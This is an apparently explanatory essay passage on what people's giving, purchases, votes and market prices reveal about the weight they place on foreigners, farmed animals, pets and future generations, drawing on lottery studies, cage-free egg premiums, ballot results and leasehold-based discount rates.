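A donor who puts a constant weight on poor recipients would give a larger share of her money as she got richer, so the fact that richer people give more dollars is only weak evidence that generosity grows with wealth. A flat share suggests that her weight on recipients falls as she gets richer, or that she follows a rule of thumb, such as giving a fixed percentage, which has little to do with how much weight she gives them.

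Americans have become much richer in recent decades without giving a larger share of their income. According to Uchida, individual giving peaked at 2.4 percent of disposable income in 2000 and again in 2005. By 2023 it had fallen to 1.7 percent, the lowest level since 1995, and it has stayed there. Over a longer period, government aid has also grown in dollars but shrunk as a share.

Much else changed over the same years, so this decline does not show that wealth made Americans less generous. Donations to religion, the largest category, have grown by only 1.2 percent since 2005. Some people may also feel that giving is now a job for billionaires. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of people who had stopped donating. Among those with household incomes above $70,000, 59 percent agreed that people with significantly more money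 should give instead of them. Their answer resembles the free riding among donor governments, although it could also be an excuse.

American tax records make poor people appear to donate a larger share of their income than the middle class does, because the records leave out poor households that give little. They show donations only for households that itemise their deductions, as the economist Benjamin Priday explains for Econofact. A household with a low income has to give an unusually large share of it to make itemising worthwhile, and many of the low-income households that do itemise are retired people living on savings.

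Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, avoided this problem by using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They found that richer households are more likely to give, and they give larger amounts. The share of income they give is roughly flat across incomes but rises with wealth, as Priday told Philanthropy Daily.

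How giving appears to change with wealth depends partly on whether it is measured as a share of income or of wealth. A retired couple with an income of $50,000 and savings of $2 million who donate $1,000 give 2 percent of their income but only 0.05 percent of their savings. A younger couple with the same income and no savings would have to sacrifice more to give the same share of income.

Benediktson (2018), in *Investigating the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile Using Register-Based Data*, examined about 70,000 Danish donors and found that the share of their income they gave fell as income rose. But a sample of donors omits everyone who gives nothing, so it can make a low-income group look more generous than it is if few of its members donate.

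These comparisons are all correlations. People with high incomes also differ from others in age, education and religion, any of which could affect how much they give. Rich people also don't necessarily feel rich. In the survey that CAF America reports, 44 percent of non-donors in richer countries said they couldn't afford to give, compared with 36 percent in poorer countries.

### What lottery winners do

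Lotteries provide better evidence, because chance decides who becomes richer. *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) used Norwegian administrative records from 1993 to 2021 to follow people who won prizes of different sizes at different times. Small prizes had no meaningful effect on donations. Prizes above $10,000 made people more likely to donate and raised the amount they gave, and the effects lasted for years. Donors also gave a larger share of their annual income.

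This is causal evidence that a large windfall increases giving, but the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that winners became more generous. Geys and Sørensen think that winners treat a large prize as a long-term addition to their annual income. Suppose a woman gives 1 percent of her $50,000 salary, or $500. She then wins $100,000 and thinks of it as an extra $5,000 a year for twenty years. If she still gives 1 percent of what she regards as her income, she now gives $550, which is 1.1 percent of her salary. Her recorded share has risen even though she is following the same rule. The result for shares also covers only people who donate, and winning changes who donates.

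Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and Charitable Giving*, found a smaller effect in Ethiopia, where a large lottery allocated housing. They offered lottery winners and losers the chance to give to charities. The winners had become far wealthier but were no more likely to donate than the losers. They gave slightly more money, but not a larger share of their income. A donor with a constant weight, following the simple stopping rule, would have given away a large part of the gain. The response may have been small because winners received homes rather than cash, and so may have had little more to spend at the time.

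People may also treat windfalls differently from money they earn. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (2019) reports an experiment that randomly varied participants' earnings and bonuses, in which only the bonuses increased donations. If people feel more obliged to share money they did not work for, evidence from lotteries overstates how much ordinary wage growth would add to giving. This distinction also matters for forecasts that people will spend AI-made wealth on themselves, because nobody knows whether such wealth would feel like a bonus or like earnings.

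### Support for taxes that help foreigners

Giving is voluntary, but people can also support taxes that would make everyone contribute. Lotteries also allow a causal test of whether wealth changes that support. *Pocketbook Politics* compared winners of large Swedish prizes with similar people who had not won them. The winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, but the study detected no significant change in their other political views. *Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (Andersen, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) found that winning the Ethiopian housing lottery left people's general attitudes to redistribution unchanged but made new homeowners less keen on taxing homeowners. In both countries, winners became less supportive of taxes that they would now have to pay.

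Neither study asked about help for foreigners. Givati (2025), in *Income and Preferences for International Redistribution*, used surveys from 29 countries that asked how far respondents agreed that people in wealthy countries should pay an additional tax to help people in poor countries. Support was lower in richer countries and, within countries, among people with higher incomes. Givati also sorted the countries into ten groups by national income per head, and richer respondents were less supportive in every group. Older surveys from 1999 and 2000 gave the same result.

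In Givati's model, as Emily Satterthwaite describes it in a review for Jotwell, a person values her own consumption and leisure and also cares about grants to poor people at home and abroad. A proportional tax pays for the foreign grant, so it costs her more as her income rises, while her satisfaction from the grant stays the same. The rich could therefore support the tax less than the poor do even if they care about foreigners just as much. But this depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, losing 1 percent of consumption reduces a rich person's welfare by the same amount as a poor person's, so a rich person who cared just as much about foreigners should support the tax about as strongly.

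The wording of the question may explain much of the difference between countries, because agreeing in a poor country means that someone else should pay and that one's own compatriots should benefit. The comparison within rich countries is more informative, because respondents there would be among the taxpayers, although the poorer ones may expect to pay little. Givati's findings are all correlations, and respondents pay nothing when they agree with a survey statement, so the findings do not show that people give foreigners less weight as they become richer.

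They are also compatible with the finding that richer American districts are more universalist, because Enke and colleagues measure how evenly a district spreads its gifts among American schools, whereas Givati's question is about paying more tax to benefit people abroad.

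## Meat, eggs and ballots: what people pay and vote for animals

Few people donate to help farmed animals, but almost everyone makes choices that affect them. Slaughterhouses and farmers killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The figures come from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by 1.85 percent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. The total excludes fish, which the FAO counts only by weight.

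The world produced 375 million tonnes of meat in 2025. *Meat*, a chapter of the OECD-FAO outlook, projects that consumption will reach about 412 million tonnes by carcass weight in 2035, or nearly 30 kilograms of edible retail meat per person. Consumption per person is still rising, but less than half as fast as in the previous decade. Poultry accounts for about two-thirds of the projected growth. The average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022, according to the news site Sentient. A cow yields over a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so people who replace beef with chicken cause many more deaths for the same amount of meat.

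People eat more meat as they escape poverty. Middle-income countries account for about three-quarters of the projected growth in meat consumption, while consumption in rich countries is levelling off. Low consumption in a poor country is therefore weak evidence of concern for animals, because many people there start buying meat as soon as they can afford it. The OECD attributes the slowdown in rich countries partly to worries about animal welfare, but also to ageing populations, the price of red meat, and concern about health and the environment.

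Few people give up meat altogether. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4 percent of American adults called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan. The share is much higher in India, where 39 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center they were vegetarian, but many of them belong to religious communities that discourage eating meat. Someone who has never eaten meat also gives up less by avoiding it than someone who grew up with it.

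### The price of a better year for a hen

Egg purchases show what people will pay for animal welfare more clearly than meat purchases do, because a shopper can keep eating the same food and pay extra only for how the hen lived. American hens lay 81.9 eggs a day per hundred birds, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*, or about 300 eggs per hen per year, enough to fill 25 cartons of twelve. If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per carton, a shopper pays $25 extra to give one hen a better year. A shopper who understands and believes the label but refuses to pay the extra dollar values that better year at less than $25, or under 7 cents a day.

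When she has doubts, the ceiling rises, as it does for a donor who expects some of her money to go missing. She refuses whenever

25 × premium per carton > value of the better year to her × chance that paying brings it about.

If she thinks there is an even chance that the label is accurate and that her purchase makes a difference, she may value the hen's better year at up to $50. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, she may value it at up to $250. She may also doubt that cage-free hens live much better, a point on which even animal advocates disagree. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that cage-free housing has brought minimal improvements and sometimes new problems. A shopper who agrees with PETA could refuse the premium and still care a great deal about hens.

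The $25 is also a price, not a welfare weight. To get a weight, we would have to divide it by what the shopper would pay for an improvement in her own welfare as large as the hen's. If she would pay $5,000, her weight on the hen is below 1/200, and if she would pay $50,000, it is below 1/2,000. There is no agreed way to choose between these figures.

Actual premiums vary a good deal. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate of $1 per dozen eggs from American supermarkets. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, found an average of $1.37 in Californian stores in 2018. The USDA also tracks advertised supermarket prices in its *Egg Markets Overview* (2026).

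| Prices | Caged, per dozen | Cage-free, per dozen | Premium | Cost of one hen's better year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | – | – | $1.37 | $34 |
| US adverts, 20 March 2026 | $1.80 | $3.21 | $1.41 | $35 |
| US adverts, 27 March 2026 | $1.28 | $1.80 | $0.52 | $13 |
| US adverts, 17 July 2026 | $1.02 | $2.65 | $1.63 | $41 |

The 2026 figures are for promotions, so the usual price difference may be larger or smaller. But the price changes help estimate how much shoppers value hens' welfare. A shopper who bought caged eggs on 20 March and cage-free eggs a week later may value a year of better conditions for a hen at between $13 and $35. One who bought caged eggs in both weeks values it at less than $13, unless she distrusts the label or didn't notice the offer.

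Higher production costs may not explain much of the premium. The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, puts the difference in production costs at 19 cents a dozen, or $4.75 per hen per year. Wholesale prices also suggest that the premium depends on more than costs. In the last week of March 2026, loose eggs that met California's cage-free standard sold for 90 cents a dozen, while the national price for ordinary loose eggs was $1.17. When a shopper refuses to pay an extra dollar, we can't tell whether she would have paid an extra 19 cents.

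### How many people pay it

In the Californian stores that Vukina and colleagues studied, 15 percent of the eggs sold in 2018 were cage-free. Most purchases therefore implied that the buyer valued a cage-free year for a hen at less than $34, subject to the usual doubts about labels. Some buyers who did pay for cage-free eggs may have thought they were healthier or tasted better. Consumers also vary widely around the average. Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, describes studies in which some would pay large premiums and others nothing. One review cited by Vukina and colleagues found that store data implied a significantly lower willingness to pay for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs than experiments did.

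The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 9.6 percent in 2012 to 46.4 percent in March 2026, according to USDA. Laws and company promises contributed to this rise, so it doesn't show that five times as many shoppers care about hens. Poultry Times lists ten states with laws requiring cage-free eggs, and many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs. Vesper (2026), a market-data company, reports that analysts increasingly think producers responding to these laws and promises have expanded beyond demand. Bird flu also raised the cage-free share slightly, because it killed 13.0 million caged hens in the first three months of 2026 but only 2.2 million cage-free ones. If all of those hens had survived, the share would have been about 45 percent.

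The share of hens kept on pasture is a better guide to what shoppers want, because the state laws require only cage-free housing. That share, including organic farms, grew from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 5.4 percent in 2026. In the last week of March, supermarkets advertised non-organic pastured eggs at $6.18 a dozen, $4.90 more than ordinary caged eggs. Someone who buys them all year pays about $122 extra per hen. A growing minority will evidently pay several times the cage-free premium, though again they may be paying partly for taste.

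### What voters have approved and rejected

Californians showed much more concern for hens at the polls than in the shops. In November 2018 they passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, with about 62 percent of the vote. Cage-free eggs made up 15 percent of sales that year. Economists call the difference between support for a product standard at the polls and purchases that meet it the vote-buy gap, and in California it was 47 percentage points.

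The gap was even larger in 2008. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk pointed out that about 63 percent of California voters supported a ban on small cages that year, when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs they bought came from such cages. Voters elsewhere have been less consistent.

| Place and year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Ban small cages for hens | about 63% in favour |
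| Massachusetts, 2016 (Question 3) | Ban the sale of eggs, veal and pork from closely confined animals | about 78% in favour |
| California, 2018 (Proposition 12) | Ban the sale of eggs from caged hens | about 62% in favour |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming, including for imports | about 63% against |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses | over 64% against |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban fur products | 58% against |
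| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large livestock farms | about 85% against |
| Berkeley, California, 2024 | Ban factory farms | passed |

Voters have tended to approve better housing for animals and to reject closing down a local industry. Denver voters rejected a measure that would have shut the city's only slaughterhouse, and Westword quotes an opponent who said the city had chosen to protect "jobs, heritage, and personal choice". The measure included help for workers who lost their jobs, according to the wording reproduced in Food Processing's *Denver (Colo.), Sonoma County (Calif.) Voters Reject Bans on Slaughterhouses, 'Factory Farms'* (2024). Sonoma County voters rejected a measure that could have affected almost two dozen farms. Berkeley's residents could approve a ban at no immediate cost to their neighbours because, as Sentient noted, the city had no factory farms to close.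 A few votes cannot prove that local costs decide these contests, especially as the proposals differed in other ways. Denver's fur ban also lost, though it threatened much less of the local economy than Sonoma's measure did.

The most ambitious American proposal was an Oregon petition to outlaw hunting, fishing and livestock slaughter. It did not collect enough valid signatures for the 2026 election, according to VanderHart's *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn't make November ballot* (2026). IDA USA's *WATCH the Victory! Animals Win Big as Voters Reject Cruelty* (2026) reports that voters passed animal protection measures that November and rejected a constitutional right to hunt.

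### Why people ban what they buy

The voters and the shoppers may be different people, which Norwood (2012) suggested as a partial explanation in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*. Vegans vote but don't buy eggs, and the people who turn out for a referendum may care more about animals than the average supermarket customer.

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) tested this and other explanations in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, which recreated the gap with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. If the ban passed, everyone in the group chose again from what was left.

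About 80 percent of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it, as Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*. Differences between voters and shoppers cannot explain this result, because the same individuals did both. Four other explanations did better or worse:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers think they are already buying cage-free eggs | Make the type of egg in each cookie obvious | Some support, but a gap of 15 to 20 points remained |
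| A ban helps many more hens than one purchase does | Compare groups of about five and about fifty | The gap was larger in small groups, the opposite of the prediction |
| A single vote rarely matters, so people use it to express their values | The same comparison | Again the opposite of the prediction |
| People want to go along with others | Give information about what others do | Some support |

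The remaining possibility is that people have different preferences in the two settings, perhaps thinking about the public good when they vote and about themselves when they shop. Lusk concedes that this explanation is not very satisfying, and it comes close to restating the puzzle. The ban in the experiment also hurt sellers, because between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie, depending on the version, bought nothing once the cheap one was gone.

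Vukina and colleagues think that the experiment dismissed the second explanation too quickly. They treat the welfare of hens as a public good, something that everyone who cares about hens benefits from, whoever pays for it. Let v be the most a person would pay to have one carton fewer from caged hens. In the shop, she can change only her own carton, so she buys cage-free eggs if

v > premium.

A ban changes her carton and also the N cartons that other people would have bought, while she still pays only her own premium. She votes for it if

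v × (1 + N) > premium.

If the premium is $1.37 and there are a thousand other buyers, she votes for the ban when v is more than about a seventh of a cent. So nearly everyone who cares about hens at all will support the ban, but only those who care a lot will pay extra in the shop. She free-rides in the shop much as a donor government does when it relies on others to give aid.

This argument also weakens the experimental evidence against it. If everyone else in a group of five buys the cheap cookie, a ban removes five such cookies, and the gap given by the formula is 80 percent of its maximum. In a group of fifty it is 98 percent, so the experimenters were looking for a fairly small difference. That doesn't explain why the gap went in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

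Data from 18,837 Californian voting precincts fit the theory. The gap was larger where the premium was higher, and smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, a rough measure Vukina and colleagues use for how many people don't care about hens. But the data don't establish the theory, because other theories would predict the same pattern. A higher premium discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reason for voting, and conservatives are less likely to support such measures.

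The formula is also hard to believe if taken literally. Californians eat about twelve billion eggs a year, or a billion cartons. Someone with a v of $1 would have to regard her neighbours' caged eggs as a loss to her of hundreds of millions of dollars. People who pay an extra dollar must therefore care less about each additional hen as the numbers grow, or be paying partly to avoid being responsible for a caged hen themselves.

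The formula also ignores the cost to other voters. If a voter counts her neighbours' grocery bills as fully as her own, and assumes that they don't care about hens, she should support the ban only if v exceeds the whole premium, as in the shop. So a vote for a ban can show concern for hens, but it can also show a willingness to spend other people's money on them. And because one vote almost never decides an election, her own vote hardly affects what she will pay, even though the electorate's votes together do.

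The gap between how people vote and what they buy also appears on issues that don't involve animals. In 1976, 64 percent of Michigan voters approved a compulsory deposit on drink containers, although returnable containers made up less than 15 percent of beer purchases at the time. Confused feelings about eating animals are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the gap.

### What people pay for their pets

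Americans spent $158 billion on pets in 2025, according to the American Pet Products Association's *U.S. Pet Industry Reaches $158 Billion in 2025, Poised for Continued Growth* (2026). That is about $1,660 for each of the 95 million households with pets. The total is more than five times the country's official foreign aid and more than six times what Americans gave to animal and environmental charities.

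Pet owners get company and affection in return for their spending, so it measures concern for animals only indirectly. Carlson, Haeder and colleagues' *Monetizing Bowser* (2019) tried to measure something closer to the value of the animal's life. In the study, 4,682 American dog owners imagined a new strain of flu that gave their dog a 12 percent chance of dying within a year, and a vaccine that would reduce the risk to 2 percent. Each owner said whether they would pay a single price, chosen at random between $5 and $3,000, for the vaccine.

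Owners were willing to pay $676 on average to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Dividing $676 by 0.10 gives $6,760, which economists call the value of a statistical dog life. It expresses what owners would pay for many small reductions in risk, not what anyone would sell their dog for. The researchers thought the estimate was probably too low and recommended $10,000. By the same method, Americans value their own lives at around $10 million.

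The survey involved no real payments, and the researchers counted a yes only if the owner was very sure. Without this correction, the estimates nearly doubled. Owners' offers also varied little with how well the vaccine worked. When it cut the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 10, they offered $603, only 11 percent less for 40 percent less protection. The $10,000 figure is therefore best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

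The owners' survey answers imply a value of about $1,230 for an extra year of a dog's life, whereas most shoppers will not pay $34 to give a hen a better year. The two figures measure different things, and the second comes from purchases rather than a survey, but those differences do not easily explain so wide a gap.

Species is part of the reason. Most American donations to animal charities go to those for companion animals, even though the donors don't own the animals they help. But closeness clearly matters too, because people spend far more on their own dogs than on other people's. The survey also suggests that owners were thinking largely about their own loss. They offered $715 when the flu would cause a painful death, only $39 more than when it would cause a sudden one, and that difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. A hen has no owner who would miss her. Surveys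 of speciesism, the tendency to give beings less moral weight because of their species, address the species part of this difference more directly.

### Whether eating meat reveals indifference

The simplest interpretation of this evidence is that most people care very little about farmed animals. Suppose a woman would swap her chicken dinner for lentils if someone paid her $3, and one chicken provides four dinners. If she keeps eating chicken, sparing a chicken is worth less than $12 to her. Many people would find the swap easy and still don't make it, so sparing a chicken must be worth even less to them.

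This inference assumes that she thinks her choice spares a chicken. She may well believe that the shop will order the same number whatever she does, in which case she could care deeply about chickens and still see no point in giving them up. That belief is usually wrong about the average effect. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, about one in every 25 customers who stop buying a chicken causes it to order one crate fewer, while the others make no difference. A customer who doesn't know which group she is in should therefore expect to reduce the order by about one chicken. (The effect on farms is somewhat smaller, since lower demand reduces the price and other people buy more.) But few shoppers do this calculation, so those who keep buying chicken may be mistaken about the effect of their choice rather than indifferent to chickens. Experiments in which people can pay to spare a laboratory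 mouse avoid this problem, because the animal's fate depends directly on the choice.

The cookie experiment suggests that ignorance is only a partial excuse, because people bought cookies made with eggs from caged hens even when the experimenters made the source of the eggs obvious. Habit doesn't explain those purchases very well either, because nobody has a habit of choosing between cookies in an experiment. Ignorance and habit probably matter more in a supermarket, where shoppers are in a hurry and most meat packaging has no information about how the animal lived.

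Some of the ignorance is also deliberate. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, let survey respondents choose between seeing how farms house pregnant sows and looking at a blank screen, and a sizeable minority chose the blank screen. This fits neither side of the dispute well, because people who didn't care at all would have no reason to avoid the picture, and people who cared a great deal would want to know what they were paying for.

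Psychologists call the conflict between liking animals and eating them the "meat paradox". In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked about their concern for animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status.

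Expecting to eat meat has a similar effect. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to food animals when they were about to eat meat than when about to eat fruit. Those who played down the animal's mind also felt less bad about the meal. In another experiment, meat-eaters attributed less of a mind to an animal after reading that it would be slaughtered than after reading that it would live on a farm.

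People care less about an animal when they learn that it is food, even if it is unfamiliar and they will never eat it. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, told participants about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering and less deserving of concern than other participants did, whether or not the text described people killing it.

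These findings count against complete indifference, because people who didn't care about animals would have nothing to explain away. But they don't show that the concern is strong. If eating a piece of dried beef can reduce it, a lifetime of eating meat may eliminate it. The studies also used fairly small samples, mostly of students, and measured what people said about animals immediately before or after a meal. It is less certain that such reactions keep people eating meat for years.

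Some evidence suggests that how meat is presented affects whether people want it. In *Meat eaters by dissociation*, Kunst and Hohle (2016) showed people a roast pig either with or without its head. Those who saw the head felt more empathy for the pig and were less willing to eat it. Both groups knew the meat came from a pig, and its price and taste were the same. A shopper's choice of pork therefore depends partly on how the butcher displays it, so her purchases don't reveal a single fixed value for a pig's life.

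## Discount rates: what prices and official rules say about future generations

Decisions about sea walls, power stations and nuclear waste affect people born long after the decision-makers have died. To estimate how much weight those people get, economists look at the yearly rates at which markets and governments discount future benefits.

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At a yearly rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years counts today as

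benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, £103 next year counts the same as £100 now, after allowing for inflation. The choice of rate makes a very large difference over a century. The table shows how much one unit of future benefit counts today.

| Rate | In 30 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/1.3 | 1/2.7 | 1/7.3 |
| 3% | 1/2.4 | 1/19 | 1/369 |
| 7% | 1/7.6 | 1/868 | about 1/750,000 |

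A hypothetical sea wall costs £1 million and will prevent £100 million of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit counts as £5.2 million today, so the wall is well worth building. At 7 percent, it counts as about £115,000, which is less than the wall costs, so the government should not build it.

### Why a discount rate is not a weight

A government that uses a 3 percent rate does not necessarily care 19 times less about people living in 100 years. Most of the discount may come from expecting those people to be rich. Economists separate the two reasons for discounting with the Ramsey rule:

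discount rate = pure time preference + inequality aversion × growth in consumption per person.

Inequality aversion means the same as it did for foreign aid, but here the richer and poorer people live at different times. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people in 100 years will be 7.2 times as rich as people now. On a logarithmic curve, where inequality aversion is 1, another pound will do them only 1/7.2 as much good as it would do people now. A government that cared about them as much as about its living citizens would therefore still discount at 2 percent a year. If it expected consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, equal concern would require a rate of −1 percent, and a pound in 100 years would count for about 2.7 times as much as a pound today.

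Pure time preference discounts welfare only because it comes later, so it is the only part of the rule that weights later people's welfare. Welfare 100 years from now gets a weight of about 0.61 at a rate of 0.5 percent a year and about 0.05 at 3 percent.

Two governments can use the same discount rate but give future people very different weights. One has no pure time preference, an inequality aversion of 1.5 and expected growth of 2 percent. The other has a pure time preference of 2 percent, an inequality aversion of 1 and expected growth of 1 percent. Both discount at 3 percent, but the first weights people living in 100 years the same as people today, while the second weights them 1/7.2 as much.

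### What homebuyers pay for the next century

Homes in Britain and Singapore are among the few assets that last long enough to show what people will pay for benefits a century away. In England and Wales, a buyer can own a flat permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed number of years, as a leasehold. Leases commonly start at 99 to 999 years. The leaseholder pays nearly all of the cost up front, and the flat goes back to the freeholder when the lease ends.

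Suppose a freehold flat costs £300,000 and a 100-year lease on an identical flat costs £270,000. The freehold also includes the use of the flat from year 101 onwards, so buyers are paying £30,000 now for benefits that won't start for a century.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimated this price difference from almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013. They compared flats in the same small area, sold at the same time, with similar size, age and condition. In their simplest model, the lease sells for less than the freehold by a fraction equal to

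e^(−(discount rate − rent growth) × years left).

If a 100-year lease costs 12 percent less than permanent ownership, the discount rate must exceed rent growth by 2.1 percentage points. Rents grow by about 0.5 percent a year after inflation, so the discount rate is about 2.6 percent. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the middle of each range of lease lengths.

| Years left on the lease | Price below a freehold | Implied discount rate |
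|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 2.3% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 2.1% |
| 700 or more | about 0 | – |

These rates are much lower than the return on housing, which Giglio and colleagues put at 7 to 9 percent a year. If buyers discounted at even 6.5 percent and expected rents to grow by 2 percent, a 100-year lease would cost only about 1 percent less than a freehold. Results were similar in Singapore, where leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8 percent less than freeholds, and those with 71 to 85 years left sold for 24 percent less.

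Worse quality does not seem to explain why flats with shorter leases sell for less. Giglio and colleagues checked about 29,000 rental listings in London and found no systematic difference in rent by lease length. When they also accounted for the original length of each lease, in case short leases came with more restrictive terms, the discount for flats with 80 to 99 years left fell only from about 16 to 13 percent.

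Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, carried out the first external replication, using newly available public records for the same period and part of the UK. They found the same basic relationship between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they controlled for the original length of the lease or compared flats within the same building. Neither control had made much difference in the original study. When they grouped leases more narrowly by length, the estimates were noisy and did not fully fit a constant discount rate.

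The UK price gap is therefore real, but it may not measure how buyers value the distant future, because shorter leases may be more common in less desirable buildings. If flats in the same building sell for the same price whether they have 100 years left or 900, their buyers put almost no value on ownership beyond the first 100 years, which is the opposite of the original conclusion. However, flats in one building probably tend to have similar leases, so comparing them could easily miss a real discount. Original lease length poses a similar problem, because Giglio and colleagues noted that only 3 percent of properties sold with 125 to 150 years left had started with more than 150.

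The replication did not cover Singapore. The National University of Singapore's *NUS Study Estimates Low Long-Run Discount Rates Using Singapore Condominium Transactions* also reports low rates that decline with time. *Long-run Discount Rates* (Lai and Milcheva, 2022) examines UK homes that sold more than once and also finds support for declining rates. So the idea that people discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future has more support than the exact figure of 2.6 percent.

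Another complication is that British leaseholders can usually extend their lease for a fee, which a tribunal sets if the two sides can't agree. The fee calculation uses its own discount rate, as the Government Actuary's Department explains in *Leasehold Reform*, so buyers who expect to extend may be responding partly to an official formula. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) avoids this problem by using English sales from before 1993, when leaseholders gained these rights, but it concentrates on shorter leases, of 1 to 99 years.

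### Why a selfish buyer would pay for the year 2126

Even if the leasehold study's low rate is right, it does not follow that people are more willing to invest for future generations than economists had thought. The researchers took the rate as early evidence of this in a column for VoxEU.

A chain of selfish owners can put a high price on the distant future even if none of them looks more than a few decades ahead, because each cares about resale value. For example, a woman might buy a flat with 105 years left on the lease and plan to sell it in ten years. On the original UK estimates, the flat is worth about 10 percent less than a freehold when she buys it and about 16 percent less when she sells it with 95 years left. If a freehold flat is worth £300,000 throughout, her flat loses £18,000 in value while she owns it. She should therefore be willing to pay extra for the freehold even if she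 doesn't care at all about anyone who will live there in 2126. Her buyer will want to resell too, and so will the buyer after that.

Some buyers intend to leave the flat to their children, but like a migrant's remittances to her mother, this is very weak evidence of how much they care about strangers. People born next century can't bid for flats, so the price reflects only what living people want.

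### Setting the rate from markets or from ethics

Economists have argued about whether governments should use market rates, most famously over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a very low discount rate and called for immediate action. As Giglio and colleagues summarise the dispute, Stern argued that people may discount the future within their own lives but have an ethical reason to care about later generations. William Nordhaus objected that private capital earns 4 to 6 percent a year, so a discount rate based on market returns would be much higher.

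The best argument for market rates holds even if we give future people the same weight as ourselves. Invested at 5 percent, the £1 million for the sea wall would grow to about £131 million in 100 years, whereas the wall would save people only £100 million. We should therefore prefer to leave them the money. A low discount rate would lead us to build the wall instead and make them worse off.

People's actual saving also seems hard to reconcile with equal concern for future generations. If capital earns 5 percent, pure time preference is zero and inequality aversion is 1, the Ramsey rule implies that people should save enough for their consumption to grow by 5 percent a year. British consumption per person has grown by roughly 1.5 percent a year over the last half-century. A government that sets pure time preference to zero is asking its citizens to give up more for the future than they have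 chosen to, which a defender of market rates could call undemocratic.

Stern's side can reply that nobody will leave £1 million untouched for a century. Any generation before 2126 can spend the fund, leaving the people of that year with neither the money nor the wall. Stern's side can add that money may be a poor substitute for a stable climate, and that how much living people save doesn't show how much they owe to future people, who can't take part in today's markets. The research centre CETEx made a similar case to the British government in February 2026, arguing that any pure time preference above zero favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally, and that failures to price environmental damage bias market rates.

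Both sides are partly right. Market returns matter for choosing the cheapest way to help future people, as long as the money will reach them, but they don't determine how much help those people should get.

Even someone who accepts market rates has to choose which one to use. The 4 to 6 percent is an average return on risky investments, and much of it compensates investors for risk. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues argue in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that applying such averages to climate policy is misleading. Housing is also risky, because rents tend to fall when the economy weakens. Cutting emissions may work more like insurance, with the largest benefits when climate damage has made people poor. Investors accept lower returns on insurance, so they treat the 2.6 percent from housing as an upper limit for discounting the distant benefits of cutting emissions.

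The choice of market rate has a large effect on the implied weight. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives

pure time preference = market rate − inequality aversion × growth.

The next table shows the resulting weight on someone's welfare in 100 years if consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year. The calculation leaves out risk and treats the whole market as one planner who follows the rule.

| Market rate | Weight if inequality aversion is 1 | Weight if it is 1.5 |
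|---|---|---|
| 5% (private capital) | 1/31 | 1/15 |
| 2.6% (leaseholds) | 1/3 | 1/1.4 |
| 2% (40-year British government bonds, June 2026) | 1/1.6 | 1.3 |

In the bottom right corner, people in 2126 count for more than people alive now. The highest weight is about forty times the lowest, and most of that difference comes from how risky the asset is, which has nothing to do with concern for future people. The assumed curve also affects the weights, as it does with foreign aid.

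### How the British government chooses its rate

Governments need a discount rate to decide which projects are worth paying for. Britain's is in *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending. Until 2003 the manual used the return that the money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to a rate based on the Ramsey rule, which at least makes the weight on future people explicit.

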